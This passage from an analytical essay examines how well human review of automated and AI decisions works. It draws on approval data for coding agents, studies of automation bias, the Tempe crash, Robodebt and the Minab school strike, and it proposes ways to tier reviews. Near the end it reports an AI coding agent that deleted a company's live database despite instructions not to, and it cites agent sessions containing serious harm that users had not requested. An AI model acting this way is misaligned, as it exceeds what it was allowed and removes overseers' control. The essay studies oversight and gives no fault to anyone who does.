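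Anthropic's data from real use partly addresses the objection about other people's projects. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, possibly according to the kind of work they were doing, and an AI model graded the harm. The figures suggest that manual approval is no safer in real projects, but they can't show how much of the difference is due to the approval method.

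Outside the study, users reject only 3% of requests for permission to carry out a single action, but 39% of the whole plans an agent presents for approval. Users see plans far less often than commands, and plans deal with a subject they know, their own goals. The comparison is weak evidence about error detection, though, because a user may reject a safe plan for being dull or expensive. Plans may also be unsuitable more often than commands are dangerous, in which case equally attentive users would reject more of them.

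Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally may be consistent with a catch rate of 13.6%. An engineer who checks one change to a database she maintains is in a very different position from a tester on the sixtieth request of the day. But the study didn't test engineers in her position, so it doesn't show that the advice works.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Many laws rely on human review without any evidence that it works. Green (2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

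Green's main criticism is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from the scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of a system's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

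The way agencies set up human review makes poor results likely. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can also be harder than making one.

Green also argues that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court worried about errors and bias in a risk score called COMPAS, but allowed its use at sentencing because judges kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentence. The promise of oversight also moves blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

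Green instead proposes two stages of "institutional oversight". First, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm, given how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual judgement. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need experiments showing that they could do the job, initially with members of the public and then with the officials concerned. It would also need a plan for monitoring the reviewers afterwards. Second, the public or an elected body would have to approve the proposal. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology.

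This proposal has the great merit of putting the burden of proof on the benefits agency, which would have to plant errors in a trial and publish the share that reviewers caught before any real claimant received a refusal. Its weaknesses are expense and delay. Unaided caseworkers make mistakes too, and claimants would live with those mistakes while the council deliberated.

Testing a review arrangement on members of the public first could also mislead. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that five of the studies reporting automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task or no knowledge of it. The four studies that found no automation bias all tested experts on work that resembled their own. An agency that relied on the cheaper studies of online workers might reject an arrangement that would have worked with its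 own staff.

### When a person improves the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.23.

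That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's advice on it. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%.

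The experiments were done when AI was much weaker, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks. In an early sign of this, doctors in a trial that Sánchez reviews scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The severity of errors matters to an agency as well as average performance. A reviewer who wrongly changes three small payments but stops one refusal that would have left a family homeless has lowered the accuracy rate and may still have done more good than harm.

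Newer work suggests that the experiments may have underestimated the people in them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only ten. In experiments where participants received an explanation of the AI's advice and also learned the outcome, the combination outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.30. With explanations but no outcomes, it fell short by 0.31. The first estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no benefit, and none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the results.

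Feedback could also do harm where errors are rare. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, including one on finding abnormal blood cells, people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after each case whether they had been right. Similarly, a caseworker who hears "correct" after 99 of every 100 approvals may become reluctant to reject a claim. She would probably learn more from feedback on a set of claims with many errors.

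Other recent results vary with the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) asked participants to make their own identification before seeing advice, then counted how often they switched to a wrong answer recommended by an AI. This happened in 9.0% of cases among the general public and 3.9% among participants from West Point, the American military academy. Both figures are far below those for Dratsch's radiologists. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from combining people with AI, but usually in short-term task performance rather than patients' health.

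### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

One of the best results comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls the county should investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records, for most families. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the system labelled an investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

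A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether the screeners noticed the errors. The study compared the displayed score with the one the model should have produced.

When a call showed a score between 11 and 15, the screeners sent it for investigation almost 60% of the time if the score was too low, and about 30% of the time otherwise. They seem to have been right to send more of the calls with scores that were too low, because more than half of those investigations led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that score range.

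Screeners also resisted scores that were too high. They declined 43% of the investigations that the system had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all those it labelled mandatory, so they clearly weren't just copying what the screen showed. But the difference is modest, and they still followed the wrong label more often than not. De-Arteaga and colleagues could also only compare the displayed score with the correctly calculated one, which may itself misjudge a family.

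De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could hear the caller's account and look up the county's records, which still had the correct history. The screeners had time to do this and had learned the job before the tool was introduced. The tool also gave them only a number. A list of the records behind each score might have exposed the fault, or screeners might have seen it and decided they didn't need to look further.

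### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the ordinary programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that in the other group, an AI estimated each woman's risk to decide whether one radiologist or two would read her images. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

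*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reported that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the radiologists didn't find the extra cancers just by recalling more women. In signal detection theory, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it. The radiologists with AI also had 44% less reading to do. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group (82 compared with 93), but that difference could be due to chance.

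The trial tested radiologists and AI together and had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists corrected the AI. The experiment with ten British readers suggests that radiologists may find fewer of the cancers an AI overlooks. This could have happened in Sweden too, but if so, the additional cancers the AI helped radiologists find more than made up for it.

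### What separates the good results from the bad

Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the machine's recommendation. The Allegheny screeners had the county's records, but a caseworker given only approve and reject buttons has nothing comparable. Information alone isn't enough, though. Dratsch's radiologists could see the whole mammogram and Anthropic's testers could read the full command, yet both groups still missed errors.

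It also helps if reviewers can do the task without the machine, as the screeners and the Swedish radiologists could. In the meta-analysis, too, people improved the result where they were better at the task than the machine. But the skill may not last. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Three months afterwards, in examinations without AI, this had fallen to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group, so differences between the patients may explain the drop. Still, an agency should expect caseworkers who have only worked with a model to be weaker reviewers than colleagues who trained before it arrived.

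Sánchez hypothesizes that human review is useful only when checking takes less effort than doing the work again, which would explain why AI has helped more with screening images than with difficult diagnoses. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The experiment with 2,784 people supports part of this hypothesis, since participants corrected less when correcting took more effort.

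Objecting should also be a normal part of a reviewer's job. The screeners declined about a third of the investigations labelled mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. Claude Code's users approve 97% of single actions, so they have little practice at saying no. Good review is harder when problems are rare, but it is still possible. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened in Sweden had cancer, but those radiologists specialized in looking for rare things, and the AI showed them where to look.

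Real consequences probably make reviewers more careful, but they can't replace time, as the reported batch denials at Cigna suggest.

These studies differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. The agency caseworker who can open the payslip has the information and perhaps the skill. At nine minutes a claim, she probably has time to check the payslip but not to phone many claimants.

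## Who is blamed when control and responsibility come apart

The agency may well blame the caseworker who misses the holiday pay, because she signed the refusal. But she didn't choose to have only nine minutes for the claim, or to work with a model that is right 99% of the time. Blame can also fail because everyone involved has a good excuse, so nobody is held at fault for the warehouse worker's loss of a month's income.

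### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which somebody ought to be responsible, although nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee well enough how it will behave.
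2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so its makers and operators lose that control and foresight.
3. When such a machine does harm, they are therefore not responsible for it.

Suppose the agency's model updates itself every night from the caseworkers' latest decisions. One night it learns a link between late payslips and refusals, and the next morning it recommends refusing the warehouse worker's claim. Nobody wrote that rule or saw it before the model applied it.

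The second premise is much weaker for a model that the provider trains once and does not change afterward, because the agency can test the model on old claims before using it.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the commander did not choose this target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for its deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

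### The reply from earlier choices

A drunk driver may have no real control over the car at the moment it hits someone, but most people still hold him responsible because he chose to drink and then to drive. Similarly, someone chose to let the agency's model update itself every night without testing it in the morning. Designers, buyers and managers all make such choices before any harm occurs, and on this view one of them is usually responsible for the harm.

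How well the reply works depends on how specific foresight has to be. The drunk driver can't foresee whom he will hit or on which street, but he can foresee the kind of accident he might cause. If that is enough, the agency is responsible for wrongful refusals that it knew would happen at some rate. If responsibility requires foreseeing the particular mistake, the gap is wide. The looser standard seems right, because the stricter one would also excuse the drunk driver.

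Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He points out that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as demanding an answer, judging a person's character and imposing a sanction, and he thinks these are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), where he asks those who believe in gaps to specify when they arise and why they would be so bad. The second question is fair, because if a model halved wrongful refusals but left nobody to blame for some of the rest, most claimants would be better off.

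There may still be a responsibility gap when everyone was careful. The agency might test its model thoroughly, check it every morning and still wrongly refuse a few claims because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. Those who believe there is a gap say this differs from an accident like a lightning strike, because a caseworker who made the same decision might deserve blame. Their opponents can answer that careful caseworkers also make blameless mistakes. The opponents' view seems better, but it leaves the claimant with no one to hold to account, and she may reasonably want compensation anyway.

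### The moral crumple zone

A person may be blamed when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In this case, though, blaming the person protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the command to close it had been sent. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, which were real, but the operators also had misleading information from the panel.

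A reviewer who can do little to stop errors is an obvious candidate for this role. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, share Green's worry that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable, and compare loose talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They also point to a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. The exclusion gave companies a reason to say a system had a human in the loop and do nothing more.

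The person nearest the machine is sometimes careless, though, and Elish's idea can be used to excuse them. Investigators therefore need a way to tell a careless operator from a scapegoat.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control and argue that people can control a system without operating it from moment to moment.

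The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The main reason for paying unemployment benefit is that a person has lost her job. A model that recommends refusing a claim because of a payslip date, whether or not the claimant still works, does not track that reason.

The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and that she may be responsible for its effects. The caseworker with two buttons and no payslip does not meet this condition, because she does not know how the model treats holiday pay. The manager who bought the model and read its test results might.

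A system can meet either condition without the other. A model might respond to all the right facts while nobody in the agency understands it, or a manager might knowingly install one that responds to the wrong facts.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

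The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Changed back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
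| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and started to slow the car |

The software detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which made her path harder to predict.

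Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The car was travelling at about 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

Vasquez had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause.

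It also listed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with their growing trust in the software. Months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The company had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings.

Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash. In March 2019, a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

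The case offers little support for a responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted this sequence of classifications, but any driver knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Uber's managers also controlled the delay, the size of the crew and the camera checks. Before it resumed testing, the company put a second person back in the cars and left Volvo's braking system on.

Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. She could have braked, and watching the road was almost her entire job. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact gave her no chance to respond, but the NTSB found that she could have seen Herzberg without it. But long, uneventful drives make people inattentive, as expected from studies of vigilance, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed. Her conviction was defensible, but prosecuting only her is much harder to defend.

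Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions explain only part of this. The software failed the tracking condition because it did not respond properly to a person in the road. But the tracing condition requires only one suitable person, and Vasquez arguably qualifies because she knew that the car needed watching. An organisation could therefore satisfy the tracing condition with the person it intends to blame, unless investigators keep tracing after they reach that person.

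### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued debt notices to welfare recipients, relied mainly on dividing a year's income by 26 and used no machine learning.

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office gave the welfare agency annual totals. Suppose a casual worker stays on an employer's books all year but works only the first 13 fortnights, earning $2,000 in each. She claims benefit for the other 13 and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her $26,000 over the whole year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income while claiming benefit.

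Assume a benefit of $530 a fortnight. The income test reduces it by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that, roughly the rates in 2016. An income of $1,000 reduces the benefit by $75 + $447.60 = $522.60.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What averaging assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |
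| Benefit she received | None | $530 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None | $7.40 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $6,793.80, although she received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging is reliably correct only for people with a steady income, and many people claim benefits because they don't have one.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers looked at mismatches between the two sets of records and could ask employers for payslips before raising a debt. From 2016, the system wrote to recipients and asked them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or could no longer find payslips that were several years old, it averaged their income and calculated a debt. The old process handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the new one could start about that many in a week. The agency had removed the checks that took the most time and left recipients to prove that they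 owed nothing.

In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When a judge approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had raised at least $1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million of that.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned before it began that averaging might not be lawful without new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet left out their warning.

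Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the legal advice. Morrison rejected the findings against him. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using recipients' personal information to discourage criticism in the media.

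The consequences have been slow and uneven. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named Campbell and another former department head, Renée Leon, but could not penalise people who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how it handled a conflict of interest. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further $475 million.

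Robodebt is strong evidence against treating every automated injustice as a responsibility gap. Anyone could have worked out with simple arithmetic what income averaging would do to a casual worker, and ministers and senior officials could have stopped it at any time. It may have looked like a gap to recipients who could not find an official willing to explain a debt. Tracing the decisions took an inquiry with the power to compel documents and testimony, which few victims of automated decisions will ever get.

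Robodebt also shows an ambiguity in the tracking condition. The scheme responded very well to one of the government's reasons, recovering money cheaply, but ignored the one that the law made decisive, which was what each person had earned in each fortnight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the relevant moral reasons, so they can say that Robodebt fails the condition. But somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, and an agency that judges its own system may choose the convenient ones.

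### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182, according to the American broadcaster KEYT.

The American forces were using the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, citing a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also proposed which unit should attack a target and with what weapons. Anthropic's model Claude was part of the system and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day,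 according to the technology site The Decoder.

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Many people work in parallel and can prepare targets long before a war, so they may have had more than 86 seconds to check each one. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate, and that mistakes will follow.

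### How the school became a target

American intelligence apparently believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed the label to Central Command, which ran the campaign, according to a New York Times report that Gizmodo summarises. Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information properly.

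Officials may have had a more direct warning. Three sources told CNN that the military's platform for developing targets included alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency" (reported in The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

Reports about AI's role have changed. In March, anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause of the strike, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported much the same from former military officials and others. By September, journalists had learned of an unreleased Pentagon review, which reportedly found that reliance on Maven had contributed to it, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon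 Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target (cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

The later reports deserve more weight because they draw on a longer investigation, but almost all of this comes from anonymous sources. The accounts are also compatible, since people may have left a wrong label in a database and Maven may have processed it as designed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That could be true in the sense that the software did not malfunction, even if relying on it made the mistake more likely.

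### "A human makes the final decision"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. He also said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) states that humans selected all targets, in line with existing Pentagon policy.

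Palantir and Anthropic are probably right that somebody approved the strike. But a person who approved a target labelled as a naval base, and never saw the analyst's note or the alerts, had little more control over the mistake than the caseworker who never sees the payslip. If that person dismissed an alert, the case for blaming them is strong. We can't tell from Amodei's general statement which happened, because he did not know whether Claude was involved at all. Both companies also benefit if the blame falls on an unnamed officer, who could easily become a moral crumple zone.

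Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". In his view, an image from an intelligence agency is only the start of the work on a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Both criticisms would apply even if the military had used no AI.

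Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places blame further up the chain of command. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon adopted a policy on reducing civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon scrapped the policy and eliminated the positions. A minister who removes checks to gain speed makes the kind of earlier choice that the reply to Matthias relies on.

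### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon began an independent investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and KEYT reports that the results reached Central Command in April. The Pentagon has not released them. An official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers, which needed further examination. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

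Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, though it had been almost finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the report was still unpublished.

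On the reported facts, Minab is weak evidence for a responsibility gap. Intelligence staff controlled the label, officials could act on the alerts, and anyone who ignored a warning about old intelligence could have foreseen that a building's use might have changed. If the CNN sources are wrong about the alerts, the case against individual officers is weaker, but there is still a case against the people who cut back the checks.

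Tracing is harder to judge from outside. According to the monitoring group Airwars, the US military said after a 2024 strike in Iraq and Syria that it could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If that were also true of Minab, nobody could determine what Maven contributed. But the unreleased review apparently did determine something about Maven's contribution, so the obstacle in that case is more likely secrecy than missing records.

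The law may still leave the families with nothing. Crootof explains that war crimes require wilful conduct, that the government protects military contractors from product liability, and that neither American nor international law provides a remedy for accidental civilian harm. It is disputed whether this strike was an accident, because a UN mission found grounds to believe that it was a war crime, EconoTimes reports. Crootof, who wrote before CNN's report about ignored alerts, proposes a way to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war. The families could then receive money without proving who was at fault, which they can hardly do while the Pentagon holds the evidence.

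## What a human review should cover

Reviewers mostly catch the kinds of mistake they look for. Whoever approved the strike on Minab could have checked the weapon, the unit and the timing and still missed that the building was a school. The benefits agency's caseworker can check every sum in the refusal of the warehouse worker's claim without asking when the worker's job ended. An organisation therefore has to decide what the reviewer is for before deciding what she should see, how long she needs and what she may change.

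### Nine jobs for one person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers who require a human rarely specify what the human should achieve. They distinguish nine roles a human can have, and one person often has several at once.

| Role | Purpose | What it would take at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch wrong, ill-fitting or biased decisions | The claim file and the power to change the outcome |
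| Resilience | Take over, or stop everything, when the system fails | An off switch and staff who can decide claims without the model |
| Justification | Give reasons for the decision | Knowledge of why the model recommended refusal |
| Dignity | Treat the claimant as a person and not as a data record | Time to hear her account |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Real control over it, if any blame is to be fair |
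| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | A name on a chart |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A delay long enough to matter |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A salary |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A phone line and plain language |

A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains decisions only needs to understand the system. A caseworker who has the whole file but doesn't know how the model works can correct a refusal without being able to explain the model's mistake. A phone operator who can see the model's reasons can explain the refusal, even without the power to change it.

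A reviewer should correct factual mistakes and also decisions that overlook a person's circumstances. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate may be sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Similarly, a benefits model could correctly flag that a claimant missed a deadline but have no record that she was in hospital that week.

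The roles can also conflict. A human judge may respect a defendant's dignity better than an algorithm that predicts reoffending more accurately, and a legislature might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for that, but it should do so knowingly. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals who want to keep their jobs tend to argue that they are needed to catch errors, which makes it harder to ask whether a better algorithm would catch more.

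Michigan's unemployment agency shows how much can depend on correcting automated decisions. Its MIDAS system accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Even when a human had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference.

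The warehouse worker needs correction first, since a kind and accurate explanation of a mistaken refusal would still leave her without money for rent.

### Which decisions to hold

The agency's caseworkers have nine minutes per claim, so if they check everything, they can only check it superficially. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline marks.

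An organisation deciding what a person should review should ask how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the case is unusual, and whether a person could realistically review it. In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as payments, and for atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests letting users add their own limits, such as on purchases above a certain amount.

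The framework includes a worked case from Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work. Dayos scored each type of request to its own IT helpdesk on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight, then sorted the types into three tiers.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the request once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a selection afterwards |
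| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

This is a sensible use of engineers' time, but sorting by type has weaknesses. Dayos puts access requests in the automated tier because it counts them as fully reversible. If the agent wrongly gives someone access to the payroll, an administrator can remove the access, but that person may already have seen the salaries. The user who confirms the request may also be the person least likely to object. And since the agent judges how urgent and complex each request is, a misclassified request could bypass the engineer. A few of the audits should therefore check whether requests were in the right tier.

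Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Ghanem also asks whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind an action, and whether an independent check exists. For example, if a program reliably detects a certain kind of memory error, a person can add little on that point. Some actions can't wait for a person, such as cutting off a computer that is leaking data. For these, Ghanem would have an accountable person set limits beforehand and let the machine act alone within them, normally where it can undo the action.

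The benefits agency could use these criteria to hold refusals for review and let most grants go through. Suppose 2,000 of the month's 10,000 recommendations are refusals. Spending 40 minutes on each would take caseworkers about 1,333 of their 1,500 hours. In the remaining time, they could review 500 grants for 20 minutes each. They should choose some of those grants because they look unusual and others at random. Wrong grants can hurt claimants too, because the agency may demand the money back after they have spent it.

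Most of the benefit of this scheme comes from the extra time. Forty minutes is long enough to open the payslip, find the employer's leaving date and make a phone call.

### Seven things to check

In 2025 an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to make any changes at the time. According to Ghanem, the data survived only because the platform had a snapshot. The platform's owner then separated test data from live data, made it easier to undo changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

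Suppose the benefits agency's own agent is told to free up storage and proposes deleting 400,000 closed claim files. A reviewer can use the same list of checks for this proposal as for the warehouse worker's refusal, although the questions under each heading differ.

| Check | Refusing the warehouse worker's claim | Deleting 400,000 claim files |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | When did her job end, and what was the April payment for? | Are the files all closed, and is this the live database or a test copy? |
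| Rule | Do the regulations count holiday pay as earnings, and for which month? | How long must the agency keep claim files? |
| Circumstances | Was she ill, or unable to understand the form? | Do any of the files belong to people with an appeal under way? |
| Omitted evidence | Where is the employer's record of her leaving date? | Has anyone recently restored a backup to prove that it works? |
| Alternatives | Could the agency ask her, or pay her provisionally? | Could the agent move the files to cheaper storage? |
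| Side effects | Will the refusal also stop her help with housing costs? | Do other systems, such as pensions, read these files? |
| Authority | May this caseworker refuse a claim on this ground? | Did the person who asked for more storage have the power to order a deletion? |

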